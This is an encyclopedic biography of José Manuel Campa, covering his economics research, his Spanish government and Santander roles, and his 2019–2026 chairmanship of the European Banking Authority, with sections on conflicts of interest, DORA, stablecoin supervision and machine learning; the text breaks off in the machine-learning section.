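# José Manuel Campa: economist, Spanish official and chair of the European Banking Authority, 2019–2026

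## Campa's career before 2019, and what the EBA does

José Manuel Campa (born 1964 in Oviedo) is a Spanish economist who chaired the European Banking Authority (EBA) from 1 May 2019 to 31 January 2026. The EBA is the EU agency that drafts detailed banking rules and coordinates national bank supervisors. Before joining the EBA, Campa taught finance and economics in New York and Spain, served as Spain's Secretary of State for the Economy from May 2009 to December 2011, and worked for Santander, Spain's largest bank. He began a second term at the EBA in 2024 but resigned for family reasons, according to the agency's *José Manuel Campa resigns as Chairperson of the EBA* (2025). In March 2026 he returned to IESE Business School as a full professor in Madrid (IESE, 2026).

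### An agency that mostly writes rules

The EBA works on the rules that bank supervisors in the EU apply, and on getting them to apply those rules consistently. For most purposes, it does not supervise banks itself. National authorities do that, and since 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) has directly supervised the largest banks in the euro area. These supervisors license banks, inspect them and decide how much capital each must hold. The EBA's founding law is *Regulation (EU) No 1093/2010* (2010), which EUR-Lex publishes with all later amendments.

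Bankers and lawyers call the EU's common banking rules the single rulebook. Its core is the capital rules, a regulation (CRR) and a directive (CRD) on banks' capital, governance and risk management. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, pass these laws but often leave the technical detail to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission normally has to start from a draft by the EBA.

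Article 10, as published on EUR-Lex, sets out fixed steps for drafting a standard. The EBA consults the public, weighs costs and benefits, and asks a Banking Stakeholder Group for advice. Thirteen of the group's 30 members represent financial institutions, another thirteen represent bank employees, consumers, other users and small firms, and four are academics. The draft then goes to the Commission, which has three months to decide. If the Commission wants changes, it must return the draft with its reasons, and the EBA has six weeks to revise it. After that the Commission can reject the standard or adopt it with its own amendments, but it cannot change the text without first coordinating with the EBA. The standards must also be technical and "not imply strategic decisions or policy choices". The distinction is not always clear, because a technical decision about when a late loan counts as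 a default also changes how much capital banks hold.

The EBA can issue guidelines without going through the Commission. They are not binding like a regulation, but a national supervisor that will not follow one must explain why. The agency also reviews how national supervisors do their work, mediates when they disagree, watches for new risks to consumers, and runs EU-wide stress tests, which estimate how banks' capital would hold up in a severe recession. It must also take account of technological innovation, a duty that covered a wide range of issues during Campa's time.

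The EBA can address a decision directly to a single bank only during an emergency, after a national authority has breached EU law and failed to correct it, or when supervisors cannot settle a dispute. It can also temporarily ban or restrict a financial product in cases that EU law specifies or in an emergency. Two newer laws give it some further direct responsibilities. Under the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCAR), it supervises some issuers of large stablecoins, which are crypto tokens meant to hold a steady value. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), it and the EU's insurance and securities agencies jointly oversee the technology suppliers that financial firms depend on most.

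Campa saw developing common banking rules as the main purpose of his job. At a European Parliament hearing in February 2019, he promised to continue his predecessor's work "to build a single supervisory and regulatory framework" for EU banks, according to MNB's *José Manuel Campa takes up his position as Chairperson of the EBA*.

### What the chair can and cannot decide

The chair presides over the Board of Supervisors, which decides on rules. The heads of the national banking supervisors sit on the board and vote. The ECB, the Commission, the European Systemic Risk Board (which watches for threats to the financial system as a whole) and the two sister agencies each send a non-voting member.

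When Campa arrived in May 2019, the chair had no vote on this board. A December 2019 amendment gave the chair a vote, but only on decisions that need a simple majority, such as adopting the annual work programme. The chair still has no vote on technical standards and guidelines, which are most of what banks notice, under Article 44 in EUR-Lex's current text. Those acts need the same qualified majority as laws in the Council (55 percent of countries with 65 percent of the population). They also need a majority of the supervisors present from countries inside the euro area's system of joint bank supervision, and a majority of those present from countries outside it.

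The chair instead controls the meetings. Under Article 48, the chair prepares the work of the Board of Supervisors, proposes its agenda, convenes it and submits items for decision. Since the 2019 amendment, the chair can also call a vote at any time. If Campa wanted new guidelines on lending, he could put them before the board, argue for them and call a vote, but he could not vote himself. He did have a vote on the Management Board, where the chair and six members elected by the supervisors decide by simple majority. That board proposes the annual work programme, which gives it some influence over what the staff work on. The chair also leads the seven-person panels that look into a supervisor's alleged breach of EU law or a dispute between supervisors, and has one vote on them, as each other member does. An executive director, not the chair, manages the agency.

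The chair serves a five-year term, renewable once, and may not seek or take instructions from any government, EU institution or private body. The Council appoints the chair after the Parliament confirms the candidate, and a chair can be removed only on serious grounds. Campa's speeches express his own views, while a letter he signed as chair states the agency's position. National supervisors voted to adopt the guidelines issued during his years in office, so these don't necessarily reflect his views.

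### From Oviedo to New York and IESE

Campa studied economics and law at the University of Oviedo from 1982 to 1987, according to the European Banking Authority's *Curriculum Vitae*. He then earned a master's degree in economics in 1989 and a PhD in 1991, both at Harvard. He worked at New York University's Stern School of Business from September 1991 to June 2000, by the end as associate professor of economics and international business. In September 1999 he became a professor of finance at IESE, the business school of the University of Navarra, and his CV lists that post as continuous through his later years in government and at Santander.

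Campa also worked outside academia. IESE's *José Manuel Campa* lists consulting for the International Monetary Fund and the Bank for International Settlements, and courses on strategy and finance for the staff of several banks, including Santander, as well as teaching at Harvard and Columbia.

### Exchange rates and import prices

His best-known work in international economics is *Exchange Rate Pass-Through into Import Prices*, a 2001 paper with Linda Goldberg of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They studied how much of a fall in a country's currency is passed on to the prices it pays for imports. They revised the paper in 2004 with data up to 2003 and published the final version in *The Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2005.

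If the dollar falls 10 percent, a foreign exporter can keep its price fixed in its own currency, so that American buyers pay about 10 percent more, or keep the dollar price fixed and accept a smaller profit margin. Economists call the first producer-currency pricing and the second local-currency pricing. Pass-through is the share of the exchange-rate change that reaches the import price. In the paper's notation it equals 1 + Φ, where Φ is the response of the exporter's markup to the exchange rate. The buyer bears the full exchange-rate change when Φ is 0, and the exporter bears it when Φ is −1.

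Campa and Goldberg estimated pass-through using quarterly import prices for 23 rich countries, in most cases from 1975. They regressed the change in those prices on the change in the exchange rate in the same quarter and the four before it, controlling for exporters' costs and the importing country's GDP. The coefficient for the same quarter gives short-run pass-through, and the sum of all five gives long-run pass-through. The last two columns below apply the estimates to a basket of imports that cost 100 before the home currency lost 10 percent.

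| | Short-run pass-through | Long-run pass-through | Basket after one quarter | Basket after about a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 0.68 | 0.70 | 106.8 | 107.0 |
| Germany | 0.55 | 0.80 | 105.5 | 108.0 |
| United States | 0.23 | 0.42 | 102.3 | 104.2 |
| Average of 23 countries | 0.46 | 0.64 | 104.6 | 106.4 |

In the first quarter, exporters to the United States absorb more than three quarters of a fall in the dollar, while exporters to Spain absorb less than a third of a fall in Spain's currency. The data reject both textbook cases for most countries in the short run: full pass-through in 22 of the 23 countries and zero pass-through in 20. Full pass-through is much harder to rule out over the longer run, and the estimates for Spain and Germany are too imprecise to do so. Pass-through matters to central banks because a weaker currency moves buyers from foreign to domestic goods only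 if foreign goods become more expensive.

Several economists had argued that pass-through was falling because inflation had become lower and steadier. Campa and Goldberg compared 1975–1989 with 1990–2003 and found lower estimates in 15 of 21 countries, but few of the changes were statistically significant. They attributed most of the change to shifts in what countries import. Energy prices follow the exchange rate much more closely (average short-run pass-through 0.75) than prices of manufactures do (0.43). Manufactures had grown from under half of most countries' imports in 1980 to about 70 percent on average in 2002. If a country's imports shifted from 40 percent energy and 60 percent manufactures to 10 and 90 percent, its overall pass-through would fall from about 0.56 to 0.46 even if no exporter changed its pricing.

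Not everyone accepted this. In a later chapter, Campa and Goldberg cite three papers from 2005 that found a decline in industrialized countries, particularly for finished goods. They place their own work among the studies that dispute how large or significant the decline was.

### Do conglomerates destroy value?

The other paper, *Explaining the diversification discount* (Campa and Kedia 2000, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2002), is about companies with several lines of business. In the 1990s researchers noticed that these companies sold for less on the stock market than the values of specialized firms in the same industries would suggest. Many concluded that diversifying destroys value. Campa and Kedia replied that the comparison could not show this, because firms choose to diversify. A firm whose main business is fading has a reason to look for another one, and investors will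 have marked down its shares before it diversifies.

Campa and his co-author Simi Kedia, then at Harvard, tested the idea on American companies from 1978 to 1996. They compared each firm with itself over time, used outside influences on the decision to diversify as instruments, and modeled that decision to correct for it. The discount shrank under all three methods and became a premium in some estimates. Firms that shed businesses were also a self-selected group. Villalonga (2004) cites the paper for the finding that firms that diversified had traded at a discount beforehand, and finds a premium herself using different data.

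In a later paper, *The Berger-Ofek Diversification Discount Is Just Poor Firm Matching*, Hund, Monk and Tice report that controls for self-selection, Campa and Kedia's explanation, do not seem to remove the discount. When they repeat one of Villalonga's tests on a larger sample, the discount barely changes. They attribute the discount to the way it is measured. The standard measure compares a diversified firm with specialized firms in its industries, which are on average about 15 times smaller, and small firms are worth more per dollar of sales. A company with $400 million in sales is worth about 1.60 times its sales and one with $200 million about 1.78 times, so comparing the first with two of the second produces a discount of 10.7 percent from size alone. When Hund and colleagues weight the comparison toward firms of similar size and age, the discount nearly disappears. Campa and Kedia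 were probably right that the raw discount proves nothing about diversification, but it is much less certain that self-selection explains it.

### In the Spanish government, 2009–2011

Campa became Secretary of State for the Economy in May 2009, under the finance minister Elena Salgado, in the Socialist government of José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero. Spain's building boom had collapsed. The public deficit reached about 11 percent of GDP that year, and unemployment was near 18 percent. Spain used the euro, so it had no currency of its own to devalue.

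The work that can be attributed to Campa himself over the next two and a half years was largely international. The European Banking Authority's CV lists him as Spain's deputy at the G-20 and as a member of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules among the large economies. He was also a founding director of the European Financial Stability Facility, the rescue fund that euro-area governments set up in 2010. In Spain, the cabinet made the large decisions, and Campa was not a member of it. Another secretary of state in the same ministry handled the budget, and the Bank of Spain supervised the banks.

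In May 2010, days after the first Greek rescue, Zapatero announced cuts worth €15 billion over two years. The government lowered public-sector pay by 5 percent on average, froze most pensions for 2011, ended a payment to new parents and reduced public investment. It argued that Spain would otherwise lose lenders' trust and have to ask for a rescue. The unions, which called a general strike that September, argued that cuts in a slump are self-defeating because they cost jobs and tax revenue. The deficit fell to between 9 and 10 percent of GDP in 2010, but was still around 9 percent in 2011, when the target was 6 percent. Unemployment was close to 23 percent by the end of 2011 and kept rising until 2013. Spain never needed a full rescue of the state, but its borrowing costs fell for good only after the ECB promised in 2012 to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. The critics' argument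 is stronger on growth, but nobody can say how Spain would have fared in the bond markets without the cuts.

The savings banks were the other half of the problem. Spain had 45 of them, and many were influenced by regional politicians and had lent heavily to property developers. They had no shareholders, so they could not easily raise capital when the loans went bad. The government created a restructuring fund in June 2009 to pay for mergers, changed the law in 2010 so that savings banks could move their business into ordinary banks, and raised capital requirements in early 2011. By the end of that year, fewer than 20 groups remained. The government argued that larger, better capitalized banks could absorb the losses at little cost to the taxpayer. Critics thought the mergers combined weak lenders and delayed dealing with the losses, and they turned out to be right. Bankia, formed by seven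 savings banks, sold shares to the public in July 2011 and needed a state rescue within a year. In June 2012 Spain, by then under a conservative government, asked its euro partners for up to €100 billion for its banks, of which it used about €41 billion.

Campa left office in December 2011. In 2012 he sat on the European Commission's expert group led by Erkki Liikanen, the governor of Finland's central bank. The group recommended that large banks keep risky trading legally separate from deposit-taking.

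### Santander, 2014–2019

He joined Santander in May 2014 as head of investor relations, the office that explains a bank's results and plans to shareholders and analysts. In January 2015, diarioabierto.es (2015) reported the bank's announcement that he would move from investor relations to managing the group's dealings with its supervisors. FBF's *José Manuel Campa*, a biography from the Florence School of Banking and Finance, also dates his post as global head of regulatory affairs from 2015, although his official CV gives that title for his whole time at the bank up to March 2019.

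That meant above all the ECB, which had become Santander's main supervisor only two months before. He also dealt with the authorities that oversaw the group's subsidiaries, and he reported to José García Cantera, the head of the finance division. He was also a director of the Spanish Banking Association's foundation from 2015 and of Santander's Polish bank from 2017. He held both seats until 2019, when he moved to the EBA despite objections to a banker running the regulator.

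## Chairing the EBA: independence, record and resignation

The EBA's Board of Supervisors nominated Campa from a selection committee's shortlist on 19 February 2019 (EBA, 2019). The European Parliament then had a month to object. Campa was still Santander's head of regulatory affairs when he appeared before the Parliament's economic committee on 26 February, and members of the centre-right, centre-left and Green groups asked him about conflicts of interest.

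Campa did not deny the risk. According to Agence Europe's *If appointed head of European Banking Authority*, he said that his knowledge of banks would help him work for financial stability, and he promised not to handle any Santander file. He also offered to report back to the committee if it thought his old job had influenced a decision. Jones (2019) reports in *Incoming EU watchdog chief questions anti-money laundering plans* that Campa said he could excuse himself from an issue if he thought it presented a conflict, which would have left the judgment to him.

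The committee approved Campa by 35 votes to 8, with 5 abstentions. Support was weaker in the full Parliament, which approved him on 14 March by 287 votes to 179, with 81 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *European Banking Authority* (2019). Just over half of those who took part backed him, but the other votes may not all have reflected doubts about Santander. All the candidates were men, which the Parliament deplored in the same decision, and the German Green Sven Giegold had warned the committee that governments would take its members for "useful idiots" if they kept approving men. Campa started on 1 May.

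### The case for and against a banker

In *Greens/EFA rejects the suitability of Mr Campa for the role of Chairperson*, Giegold and the Spanish Green Ernest Urtasun argued that Campa's job lobbying regulators for Santander set him apart from other bankers. They pointed to the bank's fines over mortgages and fees, and said that such appointments helped the industry roll back the rules passed after the financial crisis. *The Chief Lobbyist Of The Biggest European Bank To Be Named Chair* (2019), from Better Finance, a group representing savers and other users of financial services, described the nomination as part of a series that included a BNP Paribas executive becoming governor of the French central bank in 2015. The group thought EU politicians had forgotten what bank failures cost the public.

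This argument could persuade even someone who did not expect Campa to do Santander favours. He had spent years arguing one side of the debate about bank rules, and he might continue to see the questions that way without noticing. A promise to stay out of Santander's affairs does not address that risk, since nearly everything the EBA writes applies to all banks.

Several points counted in Campa's favour. EU law requires the chair to know financial institutions and markets and to have experience relevant to supervision and regulation. Most people who meet that test have worked for a bank, a supervisor or a finance ministry. Campa had worked for a bank and a ministry, and had been an academic for most of his career. He had also sat on the Liikanen group, whose plan to separate trading from deposit-taking was unpopular with large banks. Spain's central bank, Banco de España (2019), welcomed the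 nomination, though it had a seat on the board that nominated him. As chair, he would have no vote on technical standards or guidelines.

### How the recusal worked

Campa sold the Santander shares he was free to sell before he started, but kept others that he had earned as deferred pay. Jo Swyngedouw, the EBA's alternate chair, explained why to three Green MEPs in the EBA's *Declaration of Interest and Banco Santander shares* (2019). The EU's capital rules oblige banks to pay senior risk-takers at least half of their bonuses in shares and similar instruments, to defer a large part for three to five years, and then to make the recipients keep the shares for a further period. Legislators wanted bankers to lose money if their risks went wrong later. The same rules left Campa with an interest in a bank that the EBA helped to regulate.

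| Campa had to hold them until | Shares | Still locked up afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 72,612 | 39,858 |
| February 2021 | 20,267 | 19,591 |
| February 2022 | 13,369 | 6,222 |
| February 2023 | 6,222 | 0 |

The 112,470 shares were worth roughly €400,000 at the time. Campa had to sell each batch within 30 days of its release, or after the EBA had published any market-moving data due around then. Swyngedouw explained why Campa could not sell earlier, but not why he could not give up the shares, which Giegold had asked about in November 2019.

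While he held Santander shares, Campa had to withdraw from decisions on matters "of direct and individual concern" to the bank, and the alternate chair would take over where necessary. He would presumably have had to hand over a dispute between national supervisors about a Santander subsidiary. But the rule was narrow, and he could still chair a board discussion of how banks should model mortgage losses, although the outcome would change Santander's capital requirement along with other banks'. The rule was harder to apply to the stress test, which covers many banks but produces a result for each one. Urtasun asked how Campa could present Santander's result while owning its shares. When the EBA published the 2021 results that July, 19,591 of his shares were still locked up.

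Campa was also banned from contact with the bank for two years. Swyngedouw described the ban in those general terms, but the published version, the EBA's *Restrictions*, covers only professional contact "in the context of lobbying and advocacy" and omits the recusal. Corporate Europe Observatory's *European Banking Authority disregards conflicts of interest* (2020) found that the agency had settled these terms on 20 September 2019, nearly five months after Campa took office. The group, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, was right that this was late and that the recusal was too narrow to address its main concern.

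His critics did not produce any evidence that he favoured Santander. Nobody seems to have published a case in which he stepped aside under the recusal, or one in which he should have and didn't. Giegold attacked the shareholding but said that Campa was "doing a good job". Campa was a keynote speaker at Santander's 2023 banking conference, well after the contact ban had expired.

### The Farkas case

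In 2019 Adam Farkas, the EBA's executive director since 2011, accepted the job of chief executive at the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), a lobby group whose members are mainly large multinational banks. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, later reconstructed the events. A recruiter working for AFME first contacted Farkas on 18 April, two weeks before Campa started. Farkas interviewed from May to July while still working on subjects that mattered to AFME's members, including how the EU should implement the latest global capital standards. AFME made him an offer on 29 July, and he told Campa on 1 August.

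The Board of Supervisors approved Farkas's move to AFME on 12 September, although the European Commission had argued for stricter terms than the draft. Farkas could not lobby the EBA for two years after leaving. For 18 months he also could not help AFME or its members on subjects he had worked on during his last three years at the agency. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 25 policy areas on AFME's list and found the EBA active in 23 of them, so complying with the second condition would have left him very little to do as chief executive.

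Campa defended the decision before the Parliament's economic committee on 4 November. In Agence Europe's *José Manuel Campa defends at European Parliament EBA decision*, he calls it an "obvious conflict of interest case" but says the EBA's legal advice was that a ban would have stopped Farkas from earning a living without offering him an alternative. This argument was weak because Farkas could have worked almost anywhere except in the financial lobby, and the EU's staff rules expressly allow an agency to forbid a job that conflicts with its interests.

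The Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, came to much the same view in May 2020 and made two findings of maladministration. The first was that the EBA should have forbidden the move. She considered a ban necessary and proportionate, and thought that if this case did not justify one, no case would. The second was that the EBA had let Farkas keep access to confidential information until 23 September, more than seven weeks after he told Campa he was leaving.

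The Board of Supervisors, where Campa had no vote at the time, had the power to forbid Farkas's move. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that Campa, who had himself just come from the industry, could hardly be expected to stop a colleague from leaving for it. That is a guess about his motives, and the national supervisors, who did have votes, also chose not to forbid the move. The delay over confidential information is harder to blame on the board, because Farkas reported to Campa and told him first. The EBA replied that its staff had stopped sending Farkas such material once he returned from leave on 26 August, though he could still have reached some of it on the agency's systems. The case is good evidence that the EBA was lax about officials leaving for the industry, but it doesn't show much about whether Campa was soft on banks when he dealt with their rules.

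His reply to O'Reilly, the EBA's *Complaint 2168/2019/KR* (2020), accepted all three of her recommendations. The agency would forbid moves where necessary, publish its criteria for doing so, and cut off access to confidential information as soon as it learned of a conflicting job. A departing chair or executive director could now expect a ban of 12 to 24 months on joining a bank or a body that lobbies the EBA. The board had already used the power in May, when it temporarily barred Farkas from joining the board of TheCityUK, another financial lobby group. O'Reilly closed the case in November 2020. The European Ombudsman's *Decision in case 2168/2019/KR* records that the coalition that had complained still objected that the EBA would weigh any ban against the right to work, as it had when it approved Farkas's earlier move.

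The Parliament was harsher, and in January 2020 it asked the EBA to reconsider. In its *Resolution on institutions and bodies of the Economic and Monetary Union*, it also asked the Commission to consider making incoming officials sell shares in the firms they would oversee, a measure relevant to Campa's situation rather than Farkas's. Two weeks later it rejected Gerry Cross, the EBA's choice to replace Farkas. Cross, an Irish regulator, had once worked for AFME. The post went in September 2020 to François-Louis Michaud, who came from the ECB and later succeeded Campa as well.

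### Capital, simplification and the banking union

In his last appearance before the economic committee, on 17 November 2025, Campa said that EU banks had a core capital ratio of 16.3 percent, compared with 12.8 percent ten years earlier under a looser definition of capital (Campa, 2025, *José Manuel Campa speech at the Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs*). This meant that for every €100 of risk-weighted assets, banks had €16.30 of shareholders' money to absorb losses. Over the same period, bad loans had fallen from 6 percent of all loans to 1.8 percent, and return on equity had risen from 6.8 to 10.7 percent. The comparison begins about four years before Campa became chair, and he attributed part of the higher profits to interest rates, so the figures reflect the work of the EU's rule-makers and supervisors more than his chairmanship.

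He wanted to keep that capital while making the rules easier to follow, a goal he preferred to call "efficiency" rather than "simplification". The EBA had just published 21 recommendations on how it drafts rules, collects data and organizes its own work. The most concrete part was a method for sorting the agency's mandates, the tasks that EU laws give it. In the EBA's *José Manuel Campa interview with Central Banking* (2025), he described ranking each mandate by its importance and by how much work it would create for banks or supervisors. An easy fix for a serious risk would go to the top of the list, while a new report that covered a minor risk but forced every bank to rebuild its data systems would go to the bottom.

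The EBA also applied the method to draft laws, so that it could tell legislators before they passed a mandate if it wasn't worth the trouble. The method is probably most useful at this stage, because once a mandate is law, the EBA can postpone it but only legislators can remove it. The ranking resolves only the easy cases, and someone still has to decide what to do about a rule that is both important and burdensome.

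Campa was similarly careful about capital buffers, the layers of capital that banks hold above the minimum. He said that nobody had wanted them to be so complicated, and that the complexity came from negotiations between people with different priorities. The EBA could help supervisors apply them more smoothly. Simplifying them would take new legislation, and those same people would have to change their minds.

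Many bankers wanted more than that. Ana Botín, the executive chair of Santander, has long argued that Europe's capital requirements are too heavy and hold back lending. For example, a bank with €16.30 of capital and a ratio of 16.3 percent has €100 of risk-weighted assets. At a ratio of 15.3 percent, it could have about €106.50. Campa answered that the 2025 stress test had found that banks could keep lending even in very bad conditions, so he saw no shortage of capital for loans.

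The evidence suggests that Campa disappointed his old employer more than he did the Greens. Giegold had feared in 2019 that putting a banker in charge would lead to a roll-back of the post-crisis rules, but capital ratios did not fall, and Campa did not ask for lower ones. Giegold's side can point to the global rules on banks' trading risks, which the EU postponed while it waited for the United States and Britain. Campa defended the delay, though the EBA did not make the decision.

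Campa himself said the single market was the part that had not worked. Cross-border banking assets held by EU banks had not grown in a decade and were at the same level as 20 years before. The EU had common rules, joint supervision in the euro area and a common fund for dealing with failing banks, but governments had never agreed on common deposit insurance. As long as each country protects its own depositors, it has a reason to keep banks' capital and cash at home, and banks gain less from merging across borders. Campa wanted governments to complete the banking union, as this shared system is known, and to judge every simplification by whether it would deepen or fragment the single market.

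He was blunter in the EBA's *José Manuel Campa interview with El Mundo* (2025). He said more than 90 percent of deposits were still in domestic banks and digital banks had done little to change that. Asked about the obstacles Spain's government had created to BBVA's bid for Sabadell, a smaller Spanish bank, he said it was "unacceptable" for member states to be the single market's worst enemy and called on the Commission to be firm. He had served in an earlier Spanish government led by the same party. He called the merger itself good to have but not necessary, since Spanish banking was already more concentrated than the European average.

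### Resignation and succession

The EBA reappointed Campa in February 2024 for a second term, which would have run to 2029. In September 2025 he told the Board of Supervisors that he would leave at the end of January 2026 for family reasons. When Central Banking asked whether policy disagreements had played a part, he said there was "absolutely no link at all with any professional issues", and nothing public contradicts him. He said that the job was temporary by definition while his family was permanent, and that he needed to give his family more time.

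Campa left on 31 January 2026, and Helmut Ettl, the vice-chair, filled in. The rules for choosing a chair had changed since 2019, when the Board of Supervisors picked one person. The Board now sent a shortlist of two to the Council and the Parliament. Agence Europe's *EU Member States choose Frenchman François-Louis Michaud to chair European Banking Authority* reported that on 4 February the member states' ambassadors chose Michaud in a secret ballot over Constantinos Herodotou, a former governor of the Central Bank of Cyprus. The European Parliament's *Appointment of the Chairperson of the European Banking Authority* (2026) records that the Parliament backed him by 536 votes to 50, with 29 abstentions, a much wider margin than Campa's. Michaud had spent more than five years at the EBA and came from a supervisor, not a bank. He took over on 16 April.

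Under the policy that Campa had sent to the Ombudsman in 2020, the Board of Supervisors could have barred him from joining a bank until as late as January 2028. He returned to teaching instead, joining the finance and economics departments at IESE in March 2026. The school also expected him to support its research centre on international finance, whose subjects include banking regulation.

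## Digital finance and machine learning on the EBA's agenda

In speeches in January and April 2024, Campa argued that innovation makes finance more productive, but people can trust it only if firms follow common rules and manage their risks well. On this view, rules can help new products spread, because few people will keep money in an app or a token that might fail without warning.

His usual principle was "same risks, same regulation", which he applied to new kinds of lender in *Expanding the boundaries of supervision in the EU* (Campa, 2024). A technology company that lends to small firms takes much the same risk as a bank that does. If its standards are looser, it may lend to borrowers who can't repay or overcharge those who can, and many such lenders might pull out at once in a recession. Campa still welcomed them, because competition should make loans cheaper. He took a similar line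 on instant payments in an interview with Central Banking, *EBA’s Campa on simplifying EU regulations and supervising stablecoins* (2025), saying that faster payments help both customers and criminals.

Mario Draghi, the former ECB president, put more weight on the burden of regulation. In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, he counted about 100 EU laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and argued that they hold back innovative companies, especially small ones. The Spanish Banking Association (AEB), on whose foundation's board Campa once sat, makes a milder request in *Banks as Catalysts for Innovation*, which calls for regulation and supervision that keep banks competitive enough to finance the economy.

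Others think the rules do too little. ECB President Christine Lagarde said in September 2025 that EU law on stablecoins still had gaps that could leave European issuers exposed in a run. The consumer organization BEUC is more concerned about fraud and data privacy, and its *Back to the Future* warns that digital finance must not harm consumers.

### DORA and the technology suppliers

Campa argued for DORA on the grounds that financial technology fails often and that few companies supply its most important parts. He said there were about 61,000 technology incidents in 2022, up more than 20 percent. That count presumably includes both short glitches and serious outages, so it is weak evidence of harm by itself. He also said that more than half of banks had reported at least one successful cyberattack in the first half of 2023.

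*Operational resilience in EU financial services* (Campa, 2023) describes a survey in which the EBA and its sister agencies for insurance and securities asked a sample of financial firms which companies supplied their technology. They found about 15,000 direct suppliers, but the market was still highly concentrated. Firms often could not replace the suppliers behind their most critical functions, or had no plan for doing so.

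DORA requires banks to manage these risks, report serious incidents, test their systems and write certain protections into their contracts. Draghi's complaint applies only partly to DORA, because it replaced technology requirements scattered across several financial laws. But it also added paperwork by requiring every firm to keep a register of its technology contracts. The three agencies use these registers to decide which suppliers are critical.

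The European Supervisory Authorities consider how much damage a supplier's failure would do to the financial system, how important its customers are, whether those customers use it for essential functions, and how easily they could switch. A supplier that looks critical can object in writing before the final decision. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) announced the first 19 designations on 18 November 2025, about ten weeks before Campa left. That was roughly one for every 800 suppliers in the earlier survey. The designated suppliers include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, and Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) also lists data centres, network companies and specialists in financial software.

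One of the three agencies leads oversight of each supplier, with a team that includes staff from national supervisors. It can demand documents, inspect premises (even outside the EU) and recommend changes. If a supplier withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the lead agency can fine it up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for at most six months. The agency can't fine a supplier for rejecting a recommendation.

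In that case the pressure has to come through the supplier's customers. If a cloud company refuses, for example, to separate two data centres that a single power cut could disable, the agencies can publish the refusal, and national supervisors can ask banks how they would cope with the outage. As a last resort, supervisors can make banks suspend or end their contracts. This threat is least believable for the suppliers that matter most, because a supplier that banks could easily drop would be less likely to count as critical.

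Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators may have only limited control over cloud providers, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries of foreign groups.

Supplier oversight can also address only part of the problem. The first annual report on incidents under DORA attributed a third of technology failures to third parties (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). At a March 2026 seminar, an official said that 38 percent of the major incidents banks reported were related to changes in their IT (summarized in Eurofi, 2026, *Cyber and digital operational resilience*). Some incidents can fall into both categories, such as when a supplier's update goes wrong. But most failures did not come from suppliers, so DORA's less prominent requirements for banks' own systems may matter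 more than supplier oversight.

In early December 2026, the list did not yet include any company that mainly develops AI models, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. At a conference in Paris on 2 December, officials said that such companies would probably meet the criteria in future (Business Quarter, *European regulators consider direct AI supervision*, 2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said that AI companies had shown interest in joining, but there was no timetable. A bank can depend on a model without a contract with its developer, for example if it buys a customer-service tool from a software company that uses the model. This makes the developers' importance harder to measure from banks' direct contracts.

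DORA covers only technology services. In September 2026 the EBA published guidelines on suppliers of other services to replace its 2019 outsourcing rules, according to Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026). The EBA had consulted on them in 2025, while Campa was chair.

### Stablecoins under MiCAR

MiCAR divides stablecoins into e-money tokens, which track the value of a single official currency, and asset-referenced tokens, which track something else, such as gold or a basket of currencies. The EBA supervises only issuers of tokens that it has classified as significant, and national authorities supervise the rest. To be significant, a token must meet at least three of seven criteria, which include having more than 10 million holders, having a total value above €5 billion, and being issued by one of the large online platforms classed as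 gatekeepers under EU competition law. Crypto exchanges and trading are outside the EBA's remit, as Campa pointed out to Central Banking.

In that October 2025 interview, he said that the EBA had not yet designated any e-money token as significant, but he expected some to qualify as the industry grew "in the coming months". In October 2026, nine months after he left, the EBA designated USDC, a dollar token issued by the American company Circle, as significant, according to Banken.nl's *EBA classificeert USDC als eerste significante e-money token in EU* (2026). On 12 November, the EBA took over supervision of USDC's reserves, liquidity and capital, while the French authority kept responsibility for governance, according to Radar Digital's *USDC is first significant stablecoin under European MiCA* (2026).

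Issuers had notified 45 e-money tokens by then, and national authorities alone still supervised 44 of them. By value, though, the EBA now supervises most of the market. CoinLab's *EBA* (2026) cites an EBA report of 1 December that puts USDC at more than 95 percent of the e-money token market under MiCAR and euro tokens at about 1 percent.

Circle's French subsidiary must now keep bank deposits equal to at least 60 percent of the value of its tokens, according to EconoTimes' *Circle’s EU USD Coin (USDC) Issuer Faces 60% Bank Deposit Rule* (2026). The minimum for ordinary e-money tokens is 30 percent. Deposits help in a run because the issuer can pay customers without first selling bonds. But they also expose the issuer to the banks, so the higher minimum could make a run triggered by a bank failure more likely. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it held $3.3 billion of USDC's reserves,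 and the token briefly fell below 90 cents.

Lagarde's objection concerned tokens that a company issues both inside and outside the EU, as Circle does with USDC. The American and European tokens are interchangeable, but each issuer holds its own reserves. In a panic, holders everywhere would prefer to cash in their tokens where the law protects them best, which is probably the EU, and the European reserves might not cover all the redemptions. She wanted the EU to bar such arrangements unless the other country had equally strong rules and the reserves could move safely across borders.

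Campa saw the same danger but thought it was mainly up to supervisors to make sure that reserves could cross borders in time. Lagarde's position is more convincing, because the EBA cannot make a foreign supervisor release reserves that its own citizens may need. Campa also thought that Europe would eventually need a way to wind up a very large issuer without harming the financial system, but that no issuer there was yet big enough to make this urgent.

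### Why better predictions are not enough for capital models

Machine learning is a set of methods by which a computer learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by hand. A hand-written rule might reject anyone whose loan payments exceed 40 percent of income. A learning algorithm uses the records of past borrowers to find which combinations of income, debt and payment history came before a default. Traditional credit scorecards also take their weights from data, but analysts choose perhaps a dozen variables and can read the weight on each one. Gradient boosting, a newer method, adds up hundreds of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones, so nobody can read the result the way they can read a scorecard.

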